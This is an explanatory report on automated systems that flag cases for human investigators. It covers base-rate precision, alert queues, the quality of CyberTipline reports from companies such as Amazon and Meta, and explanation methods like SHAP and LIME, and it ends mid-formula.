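# What Investigators Need from Systems That Flag Cases for Human Investigation

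## What a flag is and what an investigation adds

A flagging system is software that goes through records too numerous for people to read and picks out a small share for a person to examine. Banks use these systems to check payments for fraud and money laundering. Welfare agencies use them on benefit claims, online platforms on posts and accounts, employers on staff activity on company computers, and security teams on network traffic. AI companies use them on their users' activity. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known files among the company's tools for finding possible violations, alongside human review.

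A flag, or alert, is a mark that the system puts on a case to send it to an investigator. It gives the investigator a reason to look. A finding is what the investigator then concludes about a person or an event. People easily confuse the two, partly because the word "detection" suggests that the discovery has already happened. How well an investigator can get from a flag to a finding depends a good deal on the information that comes with the flag.

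### From record to disposition

A bank customer who lives on a monthly salary sells a house, and a few hundred thousand dollars arrive in the account in one morning. US bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for Bank Secrecy Act) lists property sales, inheritances and gifts as lawful events that can trigger a bank's monitoring.

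The case begins as a record of an amount, a date, two account numbers, and perhaps a payment reference. The record can establish that money moved, but it contains little about why.

A detector then tests the record, and there are four main kinds. A rule is a fixed condition written by a person, such as cash deposits of $7,000 to $10,000, just under the level that US banks must report. A list match compares a name, an account or a file with entries that someone has judged suspect. A trained model learns from past cases, labelled by people, which combinations of details tended to go with wrongdoing. An anomaly score measures how far a case departs from what is usual for the same person or for comparable people, so it needs no examples of wrongdoing.

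The house sale would pass a list match, might trip a rule about large credits, and would very likely get a high anomaly score. Each result shows only what its own test checks. Tripping the rule means that a condition holds, and a high anomaly score means that the payment is unusual. Many unusual things are innocent, as *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) points out with the example of sales that spike at Christmas.

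Models and anomaly detectors usually produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. A score of 0.9 normally means that the case ranks high among others, not that there is a 90% chance of a crime. The choice of threshold depends partly on workload, because a lower threshold flags more true cases and more false ones. Rules involve the same trade-off, depending on how broadly they are written. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network security rules, found that rules written around a broad characteristic add significantly to analysts' work, though practitioners believe they also catch more.

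Flags wait in a queue, and one that nobody opens establishes nothing about the case. It may still do harm if a later reader takes it as a bad sign.

The investigator is the first in the sequence who can bring in information from outside the detector. At a bank, this includes the customer's file, occupation and expected income, and perhaps a call to the branch. A solicitor's letter about the house would quickly settle the matter. Local knowledge also helped in earlier work by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). In their simulated alarm system, knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

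The investigation ends in a disposition, the recorded outcome with its reasons. For the house seller, the outcome is probably "closed". The record may contain little detail. FFIEC's manual advises banks to document why they did or did not file a report. However, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has since stated with the banking regulators that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), if a bank chooses to document that decision, a short statement is usually enough.

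Dispositions also change later flags. When a security rule keeps producing false alarms, analysts add an exclusion so that it stops firing in that circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) tracks nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was written, but one based on a mistaken finding of "nothing wrong here" can keep suppressing flags for years after the case closes, and nobody has the job of reviewing it.

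### Flags, findings and automatic decisions

American banking rules separate the flag from the finding sharply because a filing deadline depends on the difference. A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects facts that may call for one. FFIEC explains that this period starts when a review has concluded that the transaction is suspicious, not when software highlights it. By the same reasoning, FinCEN states that a payment at or near the $10,000 reporting threshold does not by itself require a suspicious activity report.

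Even the report does not conclude that a crime took place. Banks are not obliged to confirm money laundering, which is law enforcement's job. What counts as a finding therefore depends on the question being asked. The bank finds that the activity looks suspicious and that it knows of no reasonable explanation, and the police treat that finding as a reason to investigate.

The distinction matters as much when the subject is an employee. Angdembay (2026) notes in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* that a worker can get a high score merely because they differ from the people the detector learned from.

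A fully automated decision leaves the investigator out. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a router at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications that has handled a subset of security alerts in real time since 2020 with no human involvement, for instance by blocking the internet addresses concerned. This seems reasonable when a mistake blocks one connection from a stranger's computer, but it is much worse when a mistake stops a family's benefits. Ding and colleagues observe that a human check is often mandatory in high-stakes uses. If the person responsible for that check approves every flag without reading it, the decision is still, in effect, automated.

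### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of the cases are what it is designed to find. It flags 80% of these true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All other cases | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

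The 1,980 innocent cases with a flag are false positives, and the 200 true cases without one are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true: 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%. In general,

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ [catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

which here is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0198).

When there are 99 innocent cases for every true one, a system with a 2% false positive rate produces more false flags than true ones, because the 2% is a share of the innocent cases. People often misread it as a share of the flags and conclude that 98% of flags are right. Stefan Axelsson showed this for computer intrusion detection about 25 years ago and called it the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists it among the main causes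 of exhaustion in analysts. Specialists make the mistake too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, and they only later traced the excess to the base rate.

The detector in the example is still a good one. A flag raises the chance that a case is true from 1% to 29%, and the chance for an unflagged case falls to about 0.2%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because the detector classifies 97.8% of cases correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

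Precision falls quickly as the target becomes rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector flags 80 true cases and 1,998 false ones, a precision of just under 4%. The false-positive rate would have to drop below about 0.08% for most flags to be true cases.

Real queues can be even more lopsided. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day over four years, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The centre is a single, unusually open research network, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a bank or an insurer.

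The house sale is a benign trigger. The rule about large credits worked as its author intended, and only outside information could remove the flag, since a more accurate reading of the same record would still produce it. In the worked example, such cases are false positives because the customer did nothing wrong, but an engineer fixing the detector would treat them differently from flags caused by a misread amount.

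### What a wasted hour costs

Investigators are few, and their number rarely changes with the number of flags. The supercomputing centre's security team had nine members. If all nine spent an entire eight-hour shift reviewing alerts, each would have about eleven seconds per alert, using the low end of the range for alert volume.

Banks spend longer. US financial institutions filed 2,751,694 suspicious activity reports in 2019, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). To estimate the labour behind the initial reports, FinCEN assumed that 42% of the alerts that banks had turned into cases led to one. As Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) summarises the result, that made 5.56 million cases and about 1.8 million hours, or roughly 20 minutes a case. (The 42% leaves out alerts that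 staff had already thrown away, so precision over all alerts would be lower.)

At 20 minutes each, the 1,980 false flags in the example take 660 hours to investigate and the 800 true ones take 267. A team with only 300 hours can investigate 900 flags. If it takes them in no particular order, it will reach about 259 of the true cases and leave 541 in the queue, in addition to the 200 that the detector never flagged. If information shown with each flag let investigators close a false one in five minutes, the same 300 hours would cover about 556 true cases, more than twice as many, with no change to the detector. This is the practical reason to improve what accompanies a flag, provided that the quicker closures are as accurate as the slower ones.

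The other way to make the queue fit the staff is to produce fewer flags. U.S. Bank, which had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators in 2012, capped the number of alerts from its biggest sources. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank's staff sampled transactions just below the cut-off, and over one year an average of half of those they reviewed led to a report. The bank ended the sampling in April 2012 and kept the caps. False negatives never appear in the queue, so a system that misses many cases can look efficient unless someone samples below the cut-off. FFIEC's procedures for examiners now state that the volume of alerts and investigations "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

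Investigators make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security incidents, uses a human baseline in which experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of true alerts and correctly reject 70–80% of false ones. Applied to the 2,780 flags, those rates would leave 680 to 720 true cases and 396 to 594 false ones marked for pursuit. Between 53% and 65% of the cases pursued would then be real, compared with 29% of the original flags. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that people do as well as usual on the cases the detector wrongly flagged.

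More review therefore also means more missed cases. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), moving from minimal review to reviewing every alert cut the false-alarm rate from 0.126 to 0.007. The share of attacks caught also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the simulated analyst recognised only 90% of real attacks. Long runs of false flags may also make people's judgement worse. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites a study by Dutt and colleagues in which two groups judged the same kind of alarms. The group trained on a set where 12% were real threats caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than the group trained on a set where 52% were.

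### Who the explanation is for

"Explain the flag" can mean different things depending on who asks. An investigator working on one case needs to know what about it triggered the flag, in terms that point to something they can check. "Credit of $310,000, no comparable credit in six years" is useful because it suggests the next step, finding out where the money came from.

A developer cares less about this customer than about the pattern across cases. If house sales account for a tenth of all flags, the detector may need a new input. An explanation that reveals this will probably cover thousands of cases and describe the model's internals, so it is of little use to an investigator with 20 minutes. The roles sometimes overlap, though. Ding and colleagues designed their tool so that fraud analysts could turn an explained group of anomalies into a new detection rule.

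Auditors want to know whether the whole process is defensible, so even a good explanation of a single score would not be enough. The FFIEC expects a bank's management to document its thresholds and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and FFIEC examiners follow an alert from start to finish.

The person flagged is often told the least, despite having the most at stake. A bank customer may know the fact that would resolve the case, but needs reasons specific enough to answer. The same details, such as the exact amount that triggers a rule, would help a money launderer stay below it. American law resolves this conflict for suspicious activity reports by prohibiting the bank from telling anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed one.

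## What an investigator has to know to judge a flag

An investigator with a queue of flags has to decide whether a case deserves time, where to look first, what evidence would confirm or refute the suspicion, and when to stop. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using language models to sort money-laundering alerts, lists three ways for a bank's analyst to stop: accept the activity as explained, keep monitoring it, or escalate it to a deeper investigation. These four decisions require different information, and an explanation of the detector supplies only part of it.

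### From decisions to requirements

To decide whether to open a case, an investigator needs to know what triggered the flag and how far to trust it. The trigger is the test that fired, together with the measured value, the threshold and the period covered. "High-risk activity" is too vague a description of a trigger. Trust depends mostly on the track record. "31 of the last 400 flags from this rule led to a report" is more useful to an investigator than a bare score of 0.91.

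A flag's track record has to come from flags of the same kind, because a system with 29% precision overall may include one rule that is right 60% of the time and another that is right 2% of the time. The record also has to include enough cases. Having 31 correct flags out of 400 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 5% to 11%, while 2 out of 5 is consistent with anything from about 5% to 85%. The counts also include earlier investigators' mistakes, because they come from earlier dispositions.

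An investigator needs the underlying records to know where to look first and to check whether the detector misread one. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a fairly typical alert. It lists the three inputs that contributed most to the model's score, shows how far the account departed from its own behaviour over the previous 30 days, and gives the results of two separate anomaly detectors. None of this shows how often such alerts have been right or which records the system never consulted.

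A suggested next step helps here too, provided it could clear the person as well as incriminate them. For example, asking for proof of where a large payment came from could do either, while searching for more large payments would mostly add to the suspicion.

The evidence that would confirm or refute a suspicion is often outside the data the detector used. If a flag contains no lawful explanation for a payment, the system may have searched the property records and found no sale, or it may have no access to those records. Finding no sale is weak evidence against the customer and a lack of access is not evidence, but an empty field looks the same in both cases. A flag should therefore list what nobody has checked and show whether any person has looked at the case yet.

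Anyone who reads a case after it has been closed or passed on needs to know which version of the detector raised the flag, and when. Maintainers keep adding exclusions to security rules, so a rule with the same name may cover different activity in October than it did in March. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. By design, this definition does not cover whether the explanations were any good.

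For the house sale in the previous section, a complete flag might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the flag carries | Example | Decision it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credit of $310,000 on 3 March; the rule flags personal credits above $50,000 | Whether to open the case |
| Underlying evidence | The payment entry, the payer's name, six years of account history | Where to look first |
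| Strength and known error rate | 31 of the last 400 flags from this rule led to a report | Whether to open the case, and how long to spend on it |
| Detector's version and date | Version 14 of the rule, in force since 1 February | Closing, passing on, later review |
| What was not checked | Property records and the customer's file; no person has seen the payment | What would confirm or refute |
| Possible next step | Ask the branch for proof of the source of the money | Where to look first |

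The error rate, the version and most of the unchecked items are the same for every flag from a given detector, so the detector's owner can write them once and update them when something changes.

### The CyberTipline

US reports of suspected child sexual exploitation are a hard test for this list because the company that sends the flag rarely speaks to the police officer who investigates it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit and Congress's designated national clearinghouse, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Online companies must report apparent offences that they know about. NCMEC tries to work out where the people involved are and sends the report to the right police force.

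The law sets few requirements for what a report contains. Staca Shehan testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that companies don't have to look for child sexual abuse material, or to make their reports timely, substantive or consistent (Shehan, 2026).

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* divides reports into "referrals", which give police enough to act on, and "informational" reports, which contain too little information or concern a viral image that many people have already reported. A referral usually includes user details, the imagery and a possible location. People in the field call such a report actionable, meaning that the recipient can take a next step. Whether a report is actionable does not establish whether it is true.

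One usable fact can help police find a child quickly. In a case from February 2026, NCMEC received images of the abuse of an infant and, as Shehan described, used data embedded in the files to work out a possible address in Louisiana. Police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of the referral.

In March 2026 NCMEC sent Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, its assessment of eight companies that had together supplied 81% of the year's reports. The figures below come from the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

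| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main problems, according to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking; duplicates |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect information; none actionable |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Over 80% inactionable among reports on which police gave feedback |
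| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% inactionable at first, for lack of user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location information in 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Child victims not identified in reports about chats |

Police have no duty to give feedback and may be more likely to give it when a report annoys them, so the Snapchat percentage may not be representative. The xAI figure is more instructive. After NCMEC took its complaint to X Corp., the company behind the social network X, xAI resent all its past reports with the same suspicions but fuller user information, including locations.

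### Correct flags that nobody could use

Amazon's reports came from scanning web data that the company had collected to train AI models. The scan used hashing, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A system can be set to accept near matches, such as resized copies, but the more difference it tolerates, the more innocent files it matches.

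An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. In April, Amazon (2026) sent Grassley the results of a human review. Of 1,098,047 detections, 4,376 were abuse material, a precision of 0.4%, or about one true flag in 250. Amazon retracted the rest, which were false positives.

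Most of these flags were useless because they were wrong, but the 4,376 correct ones were useless too. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could neither trace it nor get it removed. Even a perfect explanation of each match, naming the known image and giving the exact degree of similarity, would not have included the address of the web page.

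Amazon said in its defence that it didn't have the information. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. NCMEC told Grassley that an Amazon representative had described systems deliberately designed not to collect or keep information about the content or the user. But by April, Amazon was supplying web addresses for the confirmed files where it had them. Some of the missing facts seem to have been recoverable all along, and a decision about what to store had kept them out of the reports.

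Better information about the method would have helped with the false positives. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Anyone who checked a random sample of 100 of the files would have seen the problem in an afternoon, because such a sample would have contained, on average, less than one true match.

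Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, also drafted a notice that Amazon could have sent at the start. It says that the reports are automated matches from training data, that the threshold is deliberately loose, that many matches are probably false, and that none of the material is AI-generated as far as the company knows. In a couple of sentences, the notice covers what triggered the reports, how strong the evidence is and its main weakness.

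The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, which the technical documentation defines as marking content believed to be AI-generated. But companies tick it for several reasons, and Amazon also ticked it when reporting old, real images found in AI training data. Amazon accounted for 380,000 of the 485,000 ticked reports in the first half of 2025, and for months journalists and a Senate press release described a surge in AI-made abuse imagery. This happened without anyone lying, because the field was ambiguous and readers assumed its most likely meaning.

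Hash matching works much better in Amazon's photo-storage service, from which the company reported 21,437 images in 2025, affecting 3,069 accounts. Amazon's staff verify those matches before reporting them, and each image sits in a customer's account, so the police can ask about a specific person. With the training data, a loose threshold protected Amazon against missing a real match, while NCMEC had to handle the excess reports. A sender in that position has little reason to tighten its detector unless the recipient can see the error rate.

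### When police need the detector's reasons

One type of report from Meta did lack an adequate explanation. The company uses a trained model to predict whether a user who claims to be 18 or over is a minor, based on profile details, activity and contacts. When it found a likely minor this way during an exploitation inquiry, it sent a report. Meta (2026) told Grassley that, according to police, these reports did not adequately explain why the company thought the user was a child. Officers therefore could not get court approval to demand the account's records.

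Meta reworded its description of the technology in March 2025. It also began to include users' profile biographies and at least 30 messages of conversation in its reports, in case the child had mentioned an age. In December it added a label, "Age Assertion Discrepancy", for reports where neither the conversation nor the biography contains an admission that supports the model's prediction.

Only the rewording explains the model. The messages and biographies are evidence that a judge can read and weigh without trusting the model, and an officer can tell from the label that a report lacks this evidence. The error rate matters most for reports with that label, because the officer has nothing else to judge them by. NCMEC still listed false positives from the age model among Meta's problems for 2025, though Meta disputes NCMEC's overall portrayal of its reporting.

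Whether a person has viewed the material also has legal consequences. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff, platform employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers. It reports that, because of court decisions, NCMEC no longer opens a file unless the platform confirms that a person has viewed it or that it was public. Without that confirmation, many police forces seek a warrant before they look at the file. If a platform doesn't say whether a person viewed the file, the case can therefore be delayed before anyone knows whether it is urgent.

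Labels also have to stay intact as reports pass between organisations. Meta and NCMEC agreed on a new category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC would pass on for information only. By Meta's account, a coding error at NCMEC sent those reports straight to police task forces until January 2026. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse imagery.

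### What the companies added

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports and that more of the reports were actionable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and it includes the source address, the file and the file name. xAI adds names, dates of birth, email addresses and, where relevant, the prompt a user typed to generate an image. Snapchat supplies longer chat histories and evidence that the suspect knew the child's age. Grindr has resent about 7,000 old reports with location data and has promised another 54,000.

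Discord has started to include port numbers. Many households and phones can share one internet address, and the port number helps investigators tell which device was using it. Without it, an officer with a correct flag may be unable to continue the investigation.

Almost everything on the committee's list is a fact about the case, a label or a human check, and nothing on the list describes how a model arrived at its score.

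It is hard to tell how much the reports improved, because the committee's summary doesn't give the share that were actionable before and after, or the number of arrests or children found. The summary also credits Grassley's inquiry, but that opened in April 2026. xAI had already resent its reports in 2025, and NCMEC had already noticed improvements at Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026.

Fuller reports also have limits. Grossman and colleagues' central finding is that two reports can look almost identical to an officer, each describing one person who uploaded one image, yet one investigation leads nowhere while the other uncovers ongoing abuse. The platform often doesn't have the fact that separates the two cases. About the most a sender can do then is say honestly what nobody has checked.

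### What analysts ask for

The list so far follows from the decisions investigators have to make. Researchers have also asked analysts directly what they need, though usually only a few per study. For *PIXAL*, Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six data analysts for 30 minutes each, five at a car insurer and one in health care. The analysts said existing tools gave them too little help with sorting anomalies into meaningful groups, inspecting the detector's output, and reporting the result to managers in terms that made sense to the business.

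All six wanted patterns, because their managers could do nothing with a single odd data point. None felt comfortable reporting a detector's output without inspecting it first, since a result could be statistically correct but inappropriate given what they knew about the business.

The researchers then built a tool based on these wishes, and three professional analysts who tried it found it effective. That is encouraging, but it is only three people's opinion. The analysts' work also differs from an investigation of a person. The paper's running example is a cluster of anomalies in Boston on wet winter days, which an analyst might trace to slow sales during storms. Nobody is accused of anything, and a wrong hypothesis would do little harm beyond embarrassing the analyst.

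Even so, grouping suits the CyberTipline well. Grossman and colleagues note that hundreds of reports may concern the same offender, and NCMEC complained that Meta's duplicate and fragmented reports strained both NCMEC staff and the police. An officer who sees twenty flags about one account as a single case saves time and may notice something that no single flag shows. Grouping people by shared characteristics is riskier, because a district and an age band that accurately describe a cluster of suspicious claims may also describe thousands of honest claimants.

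Almost every published account of these systems mentions that investigators need reasons in the terms they use at work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds. At first it showed analysts a feature attribution, a chart that divides the model's score among the inputs that raised or lowered it. The analysts found the charts slow to read because they had to know how the developers had defined each input. A language model now turns the chart into a short text. For example, the text describes a spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term pattern, where the chart showed a variable name made of six abbreviations and the value +0.34.

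Analysts reported that the texts helped them form a first hypothesis more quickly, though a quick hypothesis can be wrong. The paper also cites a study in which over 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing, but a fluent text about a misread account may convince people just as well.

Neither the insurance analysts' three needs nor the mule analysts' complaint about charts includes a request for an error rate, a version number or a list of what was not checked. People seldom ask for something no tool has shown them. The Amazon case suggests that they should, because the error rate was the most important missing fact about more than a million flags. Interviews are a good way to learn which parts of a display irritate people, but they are less useful for discovering what it lacks.

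### Where the wishes conflict

Compliance officers and developers want different things from a flag than investigators do. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a system, and whether people then used it depended on how easy it was to understand.

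The sample is mainly project managers, executives and vendors, with only four analysts, and it leans heavily towards European institutions. Their answers are better evidence of what organisations want from explanations than of what investigators need. The researchers also say they could not verify what participants told them.

One participant, a manager at an AI vendor, said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A regulator wants a complete record that will still make sense in three years. Another participant said financial crime investigators have targets of one to three days for clearing cases. An investigator on that deadline wants the two or three facts that decide the case, so a long record on the first screen gets in the way, even though it helps an auditor.

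Developers are used to feature attributions and find them helpful for examining a model. One participant showed them to a bank's business team, who could not follow them because they had worked for years with the coefficients of simpler statistical models. The participant had to translate each chart by hand into descriptions the team recognised. Others used language models to do the translation. One vendor warned that the resulting text may have little to do with the model's actual input and needs constant manual checking, so it saves less time than intended.

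These conflicts are partly about order and length, so presenting the explanation in layers can ease them. A participant who certifies AI systems described giving the final user a plain reason, such as a balance that is too low, and making the explanation more technical as an auditor or developer traces the decision back. For a flag, the first screen would show the trigger, the key evidence and the next step, and one click would open the version, the full attribution and the test results. The error rate belongs on the first screen too, even though a compliance department may dislike seeing "92% of these flags led to no report" on every case.

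Layers do not help when one text has to serve two purposes. The Rwandan system's designers intended its explanation to go directly into the report that the institution files with the authorities. This saves typing, but it also makes it easy for the detector's reasons to enter the official record, where the police would read them as an investigator's independent findings. Separate fields for why the system flagged the case and what the investigator established would prevent most of this confusion with almost no extra work.

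## Explanations suited to each detection method

A bank can run a fixed rule, a trained model and an anomaly score over the same account and get three flags that look identical in the queue. The flags are different kinds of evidence, and an investigator who sees the same chart of "top factors" for all three can easily mistake one kind for another.

Network methods and language models have become common alongside these methods and the list matches described earlier. A network method scores the links between accounts, people or computer processes. A language model used as a detector reads a text and judges it against written instructions.

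| Detector | What its flag establishes | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A fixed condition holds | The condition, the measured value and the threshold |
| Match against known items | The item resembles a listed one | The listed item, the closeness of the match, and who verified the listing |
| Trained classifier | The case resembles past cases that people labelled as bad | The inputs that moved the score, and the starting point |
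| Anomaly detector | The case is unusual | The people or period used for comparison |
| Network method | Some links are unusual or lead to suspect parties | The links, and the evidence about the party at the other end |
| Language model | A model judged that the text fits an instruction | The passages, the instruction and the model's version |

### Rules and matches

Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, and this holds for rules. A typical rule for finding money mules flags an account that makes more than a set number of transfers to new payees within a set number of days. Its explanation is the same rule with the numbers filled in: "nine transfers to new payees between 2 and 8 May; the rule flags more than six in seven days". This explanation is exact, and an investigator can check it by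 counting the transfers.

The count itself may be wrong, so the explanation should also list the nine transfers. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an anti-money-laundering system built and tested on about 1.56 million simulated payments. Automated tests found three errors in its input data that human code review had missed. One error caused a request for an account's outgoing history to return its incoming history. If a rule counted outgoing payments from such data, its explanation would misdescribe the customer even though it stated the rule's condition accurately.

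Rules are easy to explain, but they can be poor detectors and miss many cases that a trained model would catch. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a trained model that replaced a set of rules for detecting mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts they reviewed from the rules and 89% of those from the model, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed cases therefore rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month. The new system also gave analysts a written case for suspicion with each alert, so persuasion may account for some of the rise.

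A match against known items needs a little more explanation than a rule does. For a file, the investigator needs to know whether the two fingerprints are identical and, if not, how far they differ and how much difference the system tolerates. Name matches need similar detail. A match between "Mohamed" and "Mohammed", which differ by one letter, is very weak evidence without a date of birth.

Even an exact match establishes only that the item is the same as the listed one. If somebody put a harmless family photograph on a list of abuse images by mistake, every exact match to it would be a false alarm. The explanation therefore has to include who verified the original and when. A match also can't show who put the file on the device, which is often what the police want to find out.

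### Dividing up a classifier's score

A trained classifier has no single condition that an investigator could read. OCBC's model, for example, uses more than 280 inputs. It was trained on 2,176 customer records, 1,680 of them labelled as mules based on police seizure orders or the bank's own investigations. A high score means that an account resembles those that the police or the bank have treated as mules.

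Feature attribution is the usual way to explain such a score. It has an additive form:

score = baseline + contribution₁ + contribution₂ + … + contributionₙ

The baseline is the score the model would give with no information about the case, normally its average score over a reference set of cases. Each contribution is the amount by which one input raised or lowered the score from the baseline.

Dividing the credit for a score among its inputs is difficult because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model scores accounts from 0 to 100 on two inputs, the number of new payers and how quickly money leaves. The average score is 5 when neither input is known, 15 given only that there are many new payers, 10 given only that money leaves quickly, and 60 given both. If the payers are counted first, they add 10 points and the speed adds 45. If the speed is counted first, it adds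 5 points and the payers add 50.

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a solution in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players: average over all the orders. The payers get (10 + 50) ÷ 2 = 30 points and the speed gets (45 + 5) ÷ 2 = 25. Together with the baseline of 5, this makes 60. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

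Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected score when i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They showed that it gives the only additive division of the score that meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the score, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. With 280 inputs there are about 10⁸⁴ sets, so most versions estimate the contributions from a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, such as OCBC's, TreeSHAP uses the structure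 of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

The proof of uniqueness makes SHAP sound more objective than it is, because somebody still has to choose how to handle an input that is treated as unknown. One approach replaces it with values drawn at random from other customers, which can produce impossible accounts, such as one with eleven payers and no money received. Another uses only values that fit the known inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. When two inputs are perfectly correlated, the resulting contributions can differ by an arbitrary factor.

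Inputs in fraud detection are rarely independent. OCBC computes many of its inputs over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so one busy week can raise four versions of the same count. SHAP may divide the contribution among all four, and the system passes only the ten inputs with the largest contributions to the language model that writes the explanation. The four versions could take up several of the ten places, or all be left out because each one's share is too small. Grouping the versions before ranking them would probably help.

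The baseline matters too. OCBC trains on a set with one mule for every five other customers, a much higher proportion than among its real customers. A baseline taken from that set would be high, so the same account would seem to need less to cross the threshold.

An input that contributes 30 points to a score would not necessarily lower it by 30 if removed. In the two-input example, removing the payers lowers the score by 50, from 60 to 10, because speed alone counts for little. Sarpong and Commey list three readings of contributions found in published papers: that an input caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its contribution, and that it matters more than another input for the real phenomenon. Feature attribution alone supports none of them. The contributions describe a model, and drawing conclusions from them about why people commit fraud requires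 further assumptions about how the data arose.

### Approximating the model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes a different route to the same kind of chart. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for models whose internals nobody can see or understand. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text at random, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few inputs to the results by making this quantity as small as possible:

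Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

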